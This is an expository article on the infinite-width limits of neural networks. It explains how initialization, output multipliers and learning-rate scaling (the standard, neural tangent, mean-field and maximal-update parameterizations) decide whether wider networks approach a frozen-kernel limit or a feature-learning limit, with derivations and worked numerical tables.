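# Infinite-width limits of neural networks: how initialization and learning-rate scaling decide what larger models approach

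## What is an infinite-width limit, and what does a parameterization fix?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Engineers set the weights at random, then adjust them in thousands of small steps until the function fits a set of examples. The network consists of layers of units, and an infinite-width limit is the behaviour that such networks approach as the number of units in each layer grows. Theorists have studied these limits since the 1990s. The limits also matter in practice because engineers routinely choose settings on small networks and reuse them on large ones, and whether that works depends on how the large network relates to the small one.

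### The layered network and its training

Most of the theory uses the plainest kind of network, the multilayer perceptron. It takes in a list of numbers $\xi$, say the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each unit in the first hidden layer forms a weighted sum of those numbers and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$. A common choice of $\phi$ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The second layer treats the first layer's results in the same way, and so on up to the output. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, write the whole computation as

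$$h^1 = W^1\xi,\qquad x^l=\phi(h^l),\qquad h^{l+1}=W^{l+1}x^l,\qquad f(\xi)=W^{L+1}x^L.$$

Each $W$ is a table of weights. The depth, $L$, is the number of hidden layers, and the width, $n$, is the number of units in each hidden layer. The table between two hidden layers has $n \times n$ weights, which is a million at width 1,000 and sixteen million at width 4,000. The list $x^l$ contains the features of layer $l$, which are the values its units compute from this particular input. For other designs, *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks* (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2024) defines width as the number of channels in a convolutional layer, or the size of the internal vectors passed between layers in a transformer (the design behind language models).

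Training needs a loss, a single number $\mathcal L$ that measures how badly the network does on the examples. Gradient descent works out in which direction each weight would have to move to lower the loss fastest, and moves all of them a little that way:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal L(\theta_t).$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights after $t$ steps, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Training is slow if $\eta$ is too small, but if $\eta$ is too large, each step overshoots and the loss can diverge. The learning rate and the size of the random starting weights are hyperparameters, which are settings that an engineer chooses and training does not change.

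Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a researcher can record every weight, gradient and loss value during this procedure. The difficulty is that there are so many of these values and they all interact.

### One network, many sequences

A limit is a property of a sequence. The number 1/2 appears in the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., which goes to zero, and also in 1/2, 1, 3/2, 2, ..., which grows without bound, so 1/2 alone does not determine a limit.

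Suppose an engineer has trained a network of width 1,000 at a learning rate of 0.1 and now wants a wider version of it. She has to choose a learning rate for the wider network, and at least three rules seem reasonable at first glance.

| Rule for the learning rate | Width 1,000 | Width 4,000 | Width 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One over root width | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
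| One over width | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.001 |

All three rows start from the same network, so we can't choose between them by measuring that network. By width 100,000, the largest learning rate in the table is 100 times the smallest.

A parameterization is the rule that sets how starting weights, multipliers and learning rates change with width. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), which brought one such rule into practical use, defines a parameterization by these changes alone and leaves the values at any one width open. For example, if the variance of a layer's starting weights scales as one over the number of inputs, it must halve when the number of inputs doubles, but it need not equal one over that number. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) notes that each scaling rule therefore has a free constant, and that a suitable choice of constants makes two different parameterizations agree completely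 at one chosen width.

Atanasov and colleagues set the constants of a small image classifier so that it trained identically under two rules at width 64, then widened it under each. The rules were the neural tangent parameterization (NTP), under which a very wide network turns into a fixed formula for predicting from similarities between inputs, and the maximal-update parameterization (muP), under which the features keep changing during training however wide the network gets. With everything else held fixed, wider networks did worse on test images under NTP and better under muP.

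Strictly, then, a single trained model is not "in" either limit, though it may resemble one more than the other. A researcher can check this, for instance by measuring how far the model's features moved during training. But she can't predict from this alone what a model ten times wider will do, because that depends on the rule used to widen it.

Yang and Hu list three things that a parameterization scales: a fixed multiplier in front of each layer's weights, the size of the random starting weights, and the learning rate. The multiplier is not redundant, because halving it and doubling the starting weights leaves the initial network unchanged but changes how it trains. *On the infinite width limit of neural networks with a standard parameterization* (Sohl-Dickstein, Novak and colleagues, 2020) describes a wide network as a baseline network whose width has grown by a factor $s$, and compares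 several ways of growing it. One way shrinks the starting weights by a factor of $\sqrt s$, while another keeps them at their baseline size and puts a multiplier of $1/\sqrt s$ in front of them. Both produce the same random functions before training.

Now let $s=4$, so that the multiplier is 1/2. A weight behind this multiplier has half the influence on the output, so its gradient is half as large and it moves half as far. The multiplier also halves the effect of that movement on the layer's sum, so the layer changes a quarter as much per step. Adding this multiplier to the width-4,000 network while keeping the learning rate at 0.1 therefore gives that layer an effective rate of 0.025, the same result as in the bottom row of the table.

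The standard parameterization (SP), the usual default, draws each starting weight with variance proportional to one over the number of inputs to its layer, and uses one learning rate for all layers. Software such as PyTorch builds in a version of this initialization, but *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under $\mu$P* (2025) notes that the PyTorch defaults contain no rule for scaling the learning rate with width. An engineer who widens a network without changing the rate is therefore following the rule that the rate stays constant with width, perhaps without noticing, and one who searches for a new rate at each width is following some other, unstated sequence of rates.

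The choice of parameterization has visible effects at ordinary sizes. *Tensor Programs V* trained small SP networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled photos, at widths from 256 to 8,192. The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten over that range, and the best rate for the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest. Over this 32-fold increase in width, a one-over-root-width rule would have lowered the rate by a factor of about 6, and a one-over-width rule by a factor of 32. The measured shift lies between the two, which is a reason not to assume that the best learning rate follows a simple power of width in practice.

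### Sums that grow like root n and sums that grow like n

Each unit in a hidden layer adds up $n$ numbers, one from each unit in the layer below. The limit depends mostly on how this sum behaves as $n$ grows, and there are two cases.

When we multiply two lists of $n$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$, entry by entry and add up the products, the size of the total depends on how the lists are related. If the signs in one list are unrelated to those in the other, the products behave like coin flips and mostly cancel. With 10,000 entries the total is typically about 100 away from zero, and with 40,000 entries about 200, so quadrupling the number of terms only doubles the typical size of the sum. By the central limit theorem, the sum of $n$ independent terms that average zero has a typical size proportional to $\sqrt n$.

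Suppose instead that the signs in the two lists agree 55 percent of the time. The average product is now 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1. With 10,000 entries the sum is about 1,000, give or take 100, and with 40,000 entries it is about 4,000, give or take 200. By the law of large numbers, the sum grows in proportion to $n$. Researchers call the terms of such a sum "correlated", meaning that the two lists correlate with each other, so their products do not average out to zero.

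*Rethinking LoRA Initialization for Robust Asymmetric Learning Rates* (2026) puts both effects into one line. For terms with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}X_i\;\approx\;n\mu+\sqrt n\,\sigma Z,$$

where $Z$ is a random draw from the standard bell curve. A small lean is easy to miss at small $n$. In the 55 percent example with 100 entries, the systematic part is 10 and the random part is also about 10. With a million entries they are 100,000 and 1,000.

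Both kinds of sum occur in a network. The starting weights are random and independent of the data, so on the first pass they have no relation to the activations they multiply, and their sums grow like $\sqrt n$. At width 10,000, starting weights of size 0.01 therefore give each unit in the next layer an input of about 1. Gradient descent, however, builds each weight update from the activations that the training example produced. The update is therefore aligned with the activations from similar inputs, and the sum grows like $n$. An update of only 0.0001 per weight then also shifts the unit's input by about 1, so moving each weight by a hundredth of its size changes the input by as much as the starting weights contributed. At width 1,000,000, moving each weight by a thousandth of its size has the same effect.

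*Tensor Programs V* derives muP largely from this mismatch. It presents the two growth rates as rules of thumb and leaves the proofs to earlier papers in its series. The intuition assumes a width much larger than the number of training steps, but the paper's experiments suggest it remains useful well outside that range.

A quantity is $O(g(n))$ if, for large $n$, it stays below some fixed multiple of $g(n)$. It is $\Theta(g(n))$ if it also stays above some smaller, positive fixed multiple, so that the two grow or shrink at the same rate. The coin-flip sum is $\Theta(\sqrt n)$ and the leaning sum is $\Theta(n)$. A quantity that neither vanishes nor explodes as the network widens is $\Theta(1)$. For vectors, Yang and Hu apply the notation to the typical size of one entry rather than to the Euclidean length of the whole vector, which is more common. A layer of 10,000 units with activations around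 1 is therefore $\Theta(1)$, even though the vector's length is about 100.

$\Theta$ notation ignores constant factors. A quantity that stays at 0.001 at every width and one that stays at 1,000 are both $\Theta(1)$, although the difference may matter a good deal to an engineer working with a single network. $\Theta$ describes only how a quantity scales as width grows, and this scaling is also all that a parameterization controls.

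### Why study a network nobody can build

Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, concede at the outset that nobody can program a network with infinitely many units. Their reason for starting there anyway is that a finite one is so hard to calculate. Anyone who tries to write the trained network as a correction to the starting network meets an endless series of terms. Every term is random, because the starting weights are, and the final weights depend on the entire history of training. When the width goes to infinity at fixed depth, in the scaling that Roberts and Yaida use, all but the first two terms drop out, the randomness takes a simple form, and the result of training has an exact formula. From the standpoint of a single unit, so many signals arrive that their individual details wash out. (Letting the depth grow at fixed width does not help. They call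 that limit hopelessly complicated.)

In Roberts and Yaida's simplified limit, the features stay exactly as they were at random initialization. Features do change in working networks, so Roberts and Yaida go on to compute corrections of size $1/n$. Other scalings give infinitely wide networks whose features change. Roberts and Yaida warn that "taking the right limit often requires some care", and according to Simon and colleagues, much of that care goes into choosing how fast the starting weights shrink as the width grows.

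Simon and colleagues compare the method with the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles but which still describes the air in a real container. The limit for a gas also depends on what happens to the container as the number of particles grows. Physicists normally enlarge it to keep the density constant, and keeping its size fixed would give a different limit. A neural network's parameterization specifies the corresponding choice, but no option is as obvious as constant density.

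The comparison rests on a belief that Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. It holds that a practical network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one, much as a weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Making the network larger, like making the grid finer, mostly reduces the error. They acknowledge that nobody has stated the hypothesis precisely or proved it, and that it would fail if finite size had some general benefit that couldn't be obtained any other way.

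There is also a more practical motive, which *Tensor Programs V* explains with a toy problem. The task is to add up $n$ random numbers that average zero, multiply the sum by a setting $c$, and find the $c$ that gives the best score. Suppose the score is best when the result has a typical size of 2. With 100 numbers, the sum has a typical size of about 10, so the best $c$ is 0.2. With 10,000 numbers, the sum is about 100 and the best $c$ is 0.02, so reusing 0.2 would be off by a factor of ten. If we instead set $c=\alpha/\sqrt n$ and tune $\alpha$, the best $\alpha$ is 2 in both cases, so the value found on the small problem also works on the large one. Reusing settings in this way is called hyperparameter transfer. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under $\mu$P* defines transfer for the learning rate to mean that the best rate converges to a positive constant as the width grows.

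The limit a neural network approaches as it gets wider depends on how its initialization and learning rate scale with width, though people often talk as if there were only one limit. The networks people actually train may resemble one of these limits or none of them. Arguments that larger models come ever closer to some optimum may therefore assume a limit that networks in practice don't approach.

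## Why do neural tangent and maximal-update scaling reach different limits?

The two limits differ because of the multiplier in front of the network's output. If this multiplier shrinks like one over the square root of the width, a very wide network can fit its training examples while each hidden unit barely changes. If it shrinks like one over the width, the output can't change until the hidden units have changed noticeably. A network with one hidden layer is enough to show this.

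In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved the kernel limit for networks of any fixed depth. The feature-learning limit for one hidden layer, usually called the mean-field limit, comes from *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks* by Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018) and from papers of the same year by Chizat and Bach, by Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, and by Sirignano and Spiliopoulos. muP, which Yang and Hu proposed in 2020, extends the mean-field limit to deep networks.

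### Two multipliers for one hidden layer

Let the input be a single number $\xi$. Each of the $n$ hidden units has an incoming weight $u_i$ and an outgoing weight $v_i$, and the network computes

$$f(\xi)=m\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i\,\phi(u_i\xi).$$

All weights start as independent draws from the standard normal distribution, so their typical size is 1. The multiplier $m$ is $1/\sqrt n$ under neural tangent scaling and $1/n$ under mean-field scaling.

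Now take one step of gradient descent on one example with target $y$. Write $\chi$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. When the loss is half the squared error, $\chi$ is simply $f-y$. By the chain rule, the step changes each incoming weight by

$$\Delta u_i=-\eta\,m\,\chi\,v_i\,\phi'(u_i\xi)\,\xi.$$

Apart from $\eta$ and $m$, nothing on the right-hand side grows or shrinks with $n$, so each hidden weight moves by about $\eta m$.

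To find how much each unit changes the output, we multiply $\Delta u_i$ by the effect of $u_i$ on the output, $m\,v_i\,\phi'(u_i\xi)\,\xi$, which gives $-\eta m^2\chi\,v_i^2\,\phi'(u_i\xi)^2\,\xi^2$. The outgoing weight $v_i$ is now squared because it affects both the size of the update and the effect of that update on the output. All the units therefore move the output in the same direction, and the sum of their $n$ contributions grows like $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$. The changes in the outgoing weights contribute a similar sum of squares, so the total change in the output is about $\eta m^2 n$.

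We want this to be of order one, since otherwise the network either learns nothing or blows up as it widens. That requires $\eta\approx 1/(m^2n)$, and putting this rate into $\eta m$ gives

$$\text{movement of each hidden weight}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{mn}.$$

With $m=1/\sqrt n$, the learning rate is constant and each hidden weight moves by about $1/\sqrt n$. With $m=1/n$, the learning rate is proportional to $n$ and each hidden weight moves by order one. The table leaves out constant factors.

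| Scaling | Width | Multiplier | Learning rate | Movement of a hidden weight | Movement of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural tangent | 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Neural tangent | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Neural tangent | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Mean-field | 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean-field | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean-field | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |

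Under neural tangent scaling, the output of a network of width 1,000,000 can move by 1 even though no hidden weight moves by more than about 0.001. Each unit's shift of 0.001 is multiplied by 0.001, so it changes the output by a millionth, and a million such changes in the same direction add up to 1. Jacot and colleagues note in their proof that the variation of any single activation shrinks with width, but the collective variation remains significant.

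Under mean-field scaling the output is a plain average over the units, and an average can't move by 1 unless typical units move by about 1. The neural tangent output is $\sqrt n$ times an average, so it magnifies a small shift that the units share.

The multiplier also affects the output before training. The starting weights are random, so the sum over the $n$ units is about $\sqrt n$ in size. Dividing the sum by $\sqrt n$ gives a random function whose size stays about the same as the network widens, while dividing by $n$ gives one of size about $1/\sqrt n$, which shrinks to zero.

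### The tangent kernel and what happens when it freezes

If the hidden units stay where they are, we need some other way to describe what training does. The tangent kernel compares two inputs by comparing the output's gradients at those inputs:

$$K(\xi,\xi')=\nabla_\theta f(\xi)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(\xi').$$

If this inner product is large, weight changes that raise the output at $\xi$ also raise it at $\xi'$. If it is zero, training on one input initially does not change the output at the other.

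Suppose that we train by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on a loss that adds up over the training examples. The weights move at the rate $-\eta\sum_\alpha\chi_\alpha\nabla_\theta f(\xi_\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ runs over the examples. The chain rule then gives the rate of change of the output at any input, including inputs outside the training set:

$$\frac{d f(\xi)}{dt}=-\eta\sum_{\alpha}K_t(\xi,\xi_\alpha)\,\chi_\alpha .$$

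This equation is exact for a network of any width. We can't yet use it to find where training ends, because $K_t$ depends on the weights, which keep changing.

For the one-hidden-layer network, the product of the learning rate and the kernel is

$$\eta K(\xi,\xi')=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\phi(u_i\xi)\phi(u_i\xi')+v_i^2\,\phi'(u_i\xi)\phi'(u_i\xi')\,\xi\xi'\Big]$$

under both scalings, because $\eta m^2$ equals $1/n$ in each. So the two scalings start from the same kernel, and by the law of large numbers this kernel loses its randomness as $n$ grows. They come apart only once training begins. Under neural tangent scaling each term in the average changes by about $1/\sqrt n$, so the average stays constant in the limit. Under mean-field scaling each term changes by order one, and in general the average does too.

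Jacot and colleagues proved that the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide deep network stays constant when the network is trained for a fixed time. Their proof assumes a smooth nonlinearity and takes the layer widths to infinity one after another, though they expect the result to hold more generally. They also tested ReLU networks, which the proof doesn't cover because ReLU isn't smooth. After 200 training steps, the kernel had visibly grown at width 500 but had hardly changed at width 10,000.

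A frozen kernel turns training into linear regression. When the weights stay close to their starting values $\theta_0$, a straight-line approximation describes the network well:

$$f(\xi;\theta)\approx f(\xi;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(\xi;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The gradient at $\theta_0$ is a vector computed from the input. For our network, half of its entries are $\phi(u_i\xi)/\sqrt n$, the random network's features before training. The other half are $v_i\phi'(u_i\xi)\,\xi/\sqrt n$, which come from the same random weights. Training changes only the coefficients $\theta-\theta_0$ that multiply these entries, so the network performs regression on features fixed at initialization. The result can still be a complicated nonlinear function of the input, because the features are nonlinear in the input.

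With squared loss, the end point of training has an explicit formula:

$$f_\infty(\xi)=f_0(\xi)+k(\xi)^{\top}\mathbf K^{-1}\,(\mathbf y-\mathbf f_0).$$

Here $k(\xi)$ lists the kernel values between the new input and each training input, $\mathbf K$ is the table of kernel values among the training inputs (which must be invertible), and $\mathbf y-\mathbf f_0$ lists the errors before training. The prediction is the untrained network's output plus a weighted sum of its initial errors, and the weights don't depend on the targets. If two photographs are unrelated under the kernel at initialization, they remain unrelated during training, whatever their labels.

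The frozen kernel also determines the order in which the network learns. Jacot and colleagues split the error into components that each shrink exponentially at their own rate, which training can't change in the kernel limit. For a batch of 512 handwritten digits, the fastest component, which was nearly a constant function, had a rate of 0.0457. The next had a rate of 0.00108, about 42 times slower.

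### What replaces the kernel under mean-field scaling

There is no comparable formula under mean-field scaling. Because the output is an average over units, we can describe an infinitely wide network by a probability distribution over pairs $(u,v)$, and training changes that distribution.

Yang and Hu derive the limit one step at a time. At the start $u$ and $v$ are independent, so the average of $v\,\phi(u\xi)$ is zero. The network outputs 0, and with squared loss $\chi=-y$. One training step, with the constant part of the learning rate set to 1, then replaces every pair by

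$$v\;\to\;v-\chi\,\phi(u\xi),\qquad u\;\to\;u-\chi\,\xi\,v\,\phi'(u\xi).$$

After this step $u$ and $v$ are correlated, so the average is no longer zero and the network's prediction is nonzero. That prediction determines the next $\chi$, and the process repeats. All units follow the same rule and differ only in their starting draws. They affect one another only through $\chi$, which depends on the average. With infinitely many units the average isn't random, so $\chi$ isn't either. The original mean-field papers use continuous time instead of separate steps, and describe how the distribution of $u$ and $v$ changes using a partial differential equation.

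The reason the kernel equation fails here is easiest to see when $\phi$ leaves its input unchanged. Because both layers move at once, the change in the output then includes the term $m\,\xi\sum_i\Delta v_i\,\Delta u_i$. For a step on the input $\xi$ itself, $\Delta u_i$ is proportional to $v_i$ and $\Delta v_i$ to $u_i$, so the term equals $(\eta m\chi\xi)^2f$, where $f$ is the output before the step. Under neural tangent scaling, $\eta m$ is $1/\sqrt n$, so the term is about $1/n$ and vanishes as $n$ grows. Under mean-field scaling, $\eta m$ is 1, so the term is of order one as soon as the output has moved away from zero. A step of kernel regression cannot produce this term, because the term is quadratic in the learning rate and kernel regression changes the output in proportion to the learning rate.

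### An exact example

A small linear network shows both cases without any approximation. Let $\phi(h)=h$, and let there be one training example, with input 1 and target 1. Collect the hidden weights into lists $u$ and $v$, so that $f=m\,u\cdot v$. The loss is $\tfrac12(f-1)^2$, and under gradient flow

$$\dot u=\eta m(1-f)\,v,\qquad \dot v=\eta m(1-f)\,u,$$

where the dot means the rate of change in time. Define

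$$S=\frac{|u|^2+|v|^2}{n}.$$

This is the tangent kernel at the training input multiplied by the learning rate, as we can check by setting $\phi(h)=h$ and $\xi=\xi'=1$ in the earlier formula. Start with $f=0$ and $S=2$, for example with $u$ and $v$ at right angles and $|u|^2=|v|^2=n$. (In a wide network, random draws give $S\approx2$ automatically.)

The product rule gives the rate of change of the output:

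$$\dot f=m(\dot u\cdot v+u\cdot\dot v)=\eta m^2(1-f)\big(|u|^2+|v|^2\big)=S(1-f),$$

since $\eta m^2n=1$ under both scalings. For the kernel,

$$\dot S=\frac2n(u\cdot\dot u+v\cdot\dot v)=\frac{4\eta m}{n}(1-f)\,u\cdot v=4g\,f(1-f),\qquad g=\frac{\eta}{n}.$$

The constant $g$ is the only place where the scalings differ. It is $1/n$ under neural tangent scaling, where $\eta=1$, and 1 under mean-field scaling, where $\eta=n$. Now

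$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(S^2-4gf^2\big)=2S\cdot4gf(1-f)-8gf\cdot S(1-f)=0,$$

so $S^2-4gf^2$ keeps its starting value of 4 throughout training. Because $S$ never falls below 2, the output always reaches the target, and at $f=1$ the kernel is

$$S_{\text{end}}=\sqrt{4+4g}.$$

We can also calculate how far the weights move. The sum $u+v$ grows exponentially and the difference $u-v$ shrinks at the same rate until training stops at $f=1$. If $u$ and $v$ start with equal lengths, this gives the typical movements in the table.

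| Width | Final kernel, neural tangent | Weight movement, neural tangent | Final kernel, mean-field | Weight movement, mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.010 | 0.05 | 2.83 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 2.0001 | 0.005 | 2.83 | 0.47 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.000001 | 0.0005 | 2.83 | 0.47 |

All of these networks fit the example perfectly, so training loss alone doesn't distinguish the two scalings. Since the input is 1, each hidden unit's feature is $u_i$, and the weight movement in the table is also feature movement. The two scalings give the same network at width 1, where $g=1$ in both, and differ only as the network widens.

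Under neural tangent scaling, the kernel changes even less than the weights. At width 100, the weights move by 0.05, or 5 percent of their size, while the kernel grows by half a percent. Because $u\cdot v=0$ at the start, the first-order change in $S$ cancels and only a second-order change of about $1/n$ remains.

A growing kernel also speeds up training. The output obeys $\dot f=2\sqrt{1+gf^2}\,(1-f)$. In the neural tangent limit the solution is $f=1-e^{-2t}$, which reaches 0.9 at time 1.15. Under mean-field scaling the output reaches 0.9 at time 0.97. Similarly, Jacot and colleagues noticed in their digit experiments that narrower networks seemed to converge faster than wider ones, and they suggested that this was because the kernel grew.

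Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, solve the infinitely wide version of this network for many training examples. They assume that the inputs have equal lengths and are at right angles, and they find the same conserved quantity, with an adjustable constant $\gamma_0^2$ in place of $g$. With several examples, the kernel changes shape as well as size. For two such inputs that both have target 1, with $\gamma_0=1$, the average product of their features is 0 before training. By their formula it ends at about 0.37, so the trained network represents the two inputs as similar because they have the same target. With targets 1 and −1 it ends at about −0.37. In the kernel limit it stays at 0 in both cases.

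### Output scale, not width as such

The constant $g$ can be small for reasons unrelated to width. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) made this point about smooth models in general in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. They call training lazy whenever a model stays close to its linear approximation throughout, and they attribute this behavior to the scale of the model's output.

"On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming" starts with a model whose output is zero before training. It multiplies the output by a constant $\alpha$ and divides the loss by $\alpha^2$, so that the output still changes at a reasonable speed during training. The larger $\alpha$ is, the less the weights have to move to change the output by a given amount. Over a fixed training time, the weights move by at most about $1/\alpha$, and the model's output stays within about $1/\alpha$ of the output of its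 linearization around the initial weights. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights changes little because the weights stay close to their initial values.

In the linear example, this change replaces $g$ by $g/\alpha^2$. With $\alpha=10$, a network with only two hidden units under mean-field scaling has $g=0.01$, and its kernel ends at 2.010, the same value as at width 100 under neural tangent scaling. Increasing $\alpha$ further makes the kernel's change during training as small as we like, even with two units. Conversely, setting $\alpha=1/\sqrt n$ in the neural tangent network raises $g$ from $1/n$ to 1, and features change again at every width.

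Increasing the width $n$ leads to lazy training when the multiplier $m$ shrinks too slowly. For one hidden layer, Chizat and colleagues bound a measure of the departure from the straight-line model by roughly $1/\sqrt n+1/(mn)$. The second term is the weight movement derived above. If $mn$ grows without bound, both terms vanish and the network becomes lazy. The critical case is $m=1/n$, where $mn$ stays constant. Larger starting weights have the same effect as a larger multiplier. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, doubling every starting weight quadruples the output, which is equivalent to $\alpha=4$, provided the initial output stays near zero.

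They also trained VGG-11, a standard image classifier, at one width with $\alpha$ ranging from 1 to ten million. Accuracy fell as $\alpha$ rose and then levelled off, as we would expect if the network was turning into its linear approximation. In widened networks with $\alpha$ at ten million, essentially all the ReLU units were active for the same inputs after training as before.

Lazy training can also stop at a worse solution. Chizat and colleagues show that a lazy model with too few weights to fit all the data converges to a local minimum of the loss, and better weights may exist farther from the starting point than training goes. In their mean-field paper, Chizat and Bach found that training reaches a global minimum in the limit of infinitely many units if the starting weights are diverse enough. The two results are compatible because the first concerns a finite number of weights and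 the second an infinite number.

Chizat and colleagues accept the proof by Jacot and colleagues that wide networks with the usual random starting weights end up lazy. They add that deep networks practically require those starting weights, because weights of other sizes make the gradients explode or vanish across the layers. A feature-learning limit for deep networks therefore has to shrink the output without shrinking the signals inside the network.

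### Deep networks: the first and last layers

muP does this by leaving the weights between hidden layers as they are in SP and changing only the first and last layers. Yang and Hu explain why with a network that has two hidden layers, and therefore an $n\times n$ table of weights $W$ in the middle.

In the standard parameterization (SP), the output weights have size $1/\sqrt n$, so one training step changes each entry of the hidden weight matrix $W$ by about $\eta/\sqrt n$. Each unit in the second hidden layer sums $n$ of these changes. They are aligned with the incoming activations, so they add up and move the unit's value by about $\eta\sqrt n$. These movements are in turn aligned with the output weights, so summing $n$ of them moves the output by about $\eta n$. To keep the output stable, the learning rate must fall like $1/n$, which leaves the features moving by only about $1/\sqrt n$.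 At width 10,000, the learning rate is about 0.0001 and the features move by about 0.01. Because this movement vanishes as $n$ grows, SP with a stable learning rate also has a kernel limit.

Dividing the output by $\sqrt n$ removes this conflict. The gradients that reach $W$ become $\sqrt n$ times smaller, so a step moves the second-layer features by about $\eta$. The output also moves by about $\eta$, because the extra factor of $1/\sqrt n$ applies twice, once in the gradient and once in the output. A constant learning rate therefore moves both by order one.

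With a constant learning rate, a first-layer unit's value still moves by only about $1/n$, or 0.0001 at width 10,000, because its gradients are small and it adds up a fixed number of inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph. A unit in a later layer receives equally small gradients but adds up $n$ aligned changes. muP multiplies the first layer's output by $\sqrt n$ and makes its starting weights $\sqrt n$ times smaller, which leaves the untrained network the same. The multiplier scales both the gradient and the effect of each weight change on the output, so the first layer's values move $n$ times as far as before.

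Atanasov and colleagues take a shorter route to muP, starting from NTP. They multiply the output by $\alpha=1/\sqrt n$ and raise the learning rate in proportion to $1/\alpha^2=n$. The first layer needs no further adjustment because, in NTP, it lacks the $1/\sqrt n$ multiplier that offsets the larger learning rate in later layers, so it receives the full increase. With one hidden layer, this is the mean-field scaling from the start of the section.

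The muP output starts at zero for the same reason as the mean-field output. Each output weight, including its multiplier, has size $1/n$. Before training, these weights are unrelated to the features, so the sum over $n$ units is typically about $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.01 at width 10,000. Training aligns the features with the output weights, which raises the sum to about $n\times 1/n=1$.

Output weights of size $1/\sqrt n$ would give an initial output of ordinary size. But once the features moved by order one in a direction aligned with those weights, the output would be about $\sqrt n$, or 100 at width 10,000. Yang and Hu prove that, within the family of scalings they study, every stable scaling that learns features has zero initial output in the infinite-width limit.

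A network whose initial output is zero can still learn, because its error is then $-y$. Starting from zero also removes a source of randomness, so two infinitely wide muP networks trained on the same examples in the same order learn the same function even if their initial random weights differ. In the kernel limit, by contrast, the trained network still depends on the random initial function $f_0$, as the regression formula shows.

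The deep muP limit is much harder to calculate than the kernel limit. Bordelon and Pehlevan write the tangent kernel of a deep network as a sum over layers, where each term is the similarity of two inputs' activations times the similarity of their gradients. In the kernel limit, these similarities stay fixed during training, and the regression formula gives the result. Under muP, they change throughout training, and each depends on the others at earlier times. According to Bordelon and Pehlevan, the exact calculation takes exponential time. They instead start with a guess for the similarities, draw random units consistent with it, recompute the similarities from those units, and repeat until the values settle.

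## How many kinds of limit are there, and what decides between them?

So far we have compared an output multiplier of $1/\sqrt n$ with one of $1/n$. Infinitely many others lie between them, such as $n^{-3/4}$, and each layer of a deep network can have its own multiplier. Yang and Hu proved that any scaling in their family leads to exactly one of two kinds of limit, unless it makes training blow up or leaves the network's output stuck at its initial value. These are the kernel limit, in which features stay frozen, and the feature-learning limit, in which they move.

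### Describing a scaling by its exponents

Yang and Hu write every scaling as a set of powers of the width $n$. Layer $l$ has trainable weights $w^l$, but the network computes with $W^l=n^{-a_l}w^l$. The entries of $w^l$ start as random draws with standard deviation $n^{-b_l}$, and the learning rate is $\eta n^{-c}$, where $\eta$ doesn't depend on width. Increasing $a_l$, $b_l$ or $c$ therefore shrinks the multiplier, the starting weights or the learning rate, respectively.

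In the table, each group of three exponents gives the first layer, the layers between hidden layers, and the output layer, in that order.

| Scaling | Multiplier exponents $a$ | Initialization exponents $b$ | Learning-rate exponent $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0 as usually set, 1 for stability |
| NTP | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Mean-field (one hidden layer) | 0, none, 1 | 0, none, 0 | −1 |
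| muP | −1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |

For one hidden layer, the mean-field and muP rows describe the same network, although they have no exponent in common. This is possible because raising every $a_l$ by some amount $\theta$ and lowering every $b_l$ by the same amount leaves the starting network unchanged. The change does multiply the effect of each training step by $n^{-2\theta}$, since the multiplier scales both the gradient and the effect of a weight change on the network. Multiplying the learning rate by $n^{2\theta}$, which lowers $c$ by $2\theta$, cancels this, so training is identical at every width, not just in the limit.

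Setting $\theta=-1/2$ turns the mean-field row into the muP row. At width 10,000, the mean-field network has output weights of size 1, a multiplier of 0.0001, and a learning rate of $10{,}000\,\eta$. The muP network has output weights of size 0.01, a multiplier of 0.01, and a learning rate of $\eta$.

The same $\theta$ has to apply to every layer because the layers share one learning rate. Shifting $a_l$ and $b_l$ in only one layer changes that layer's effective learning rate, and muP uses this to make the first layer learn faster.

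### Unstable, trivial and stable scalings

A scaling is stable if the values inside the hidden layers start at order one and neither they nor the output grows with width during training. Otherwise it is unstable, and a wide enough network will eventually produce numbers too large for the computer to represent. A stable scaling is trivial if the output doesn't change during training in the infinite-width limit.

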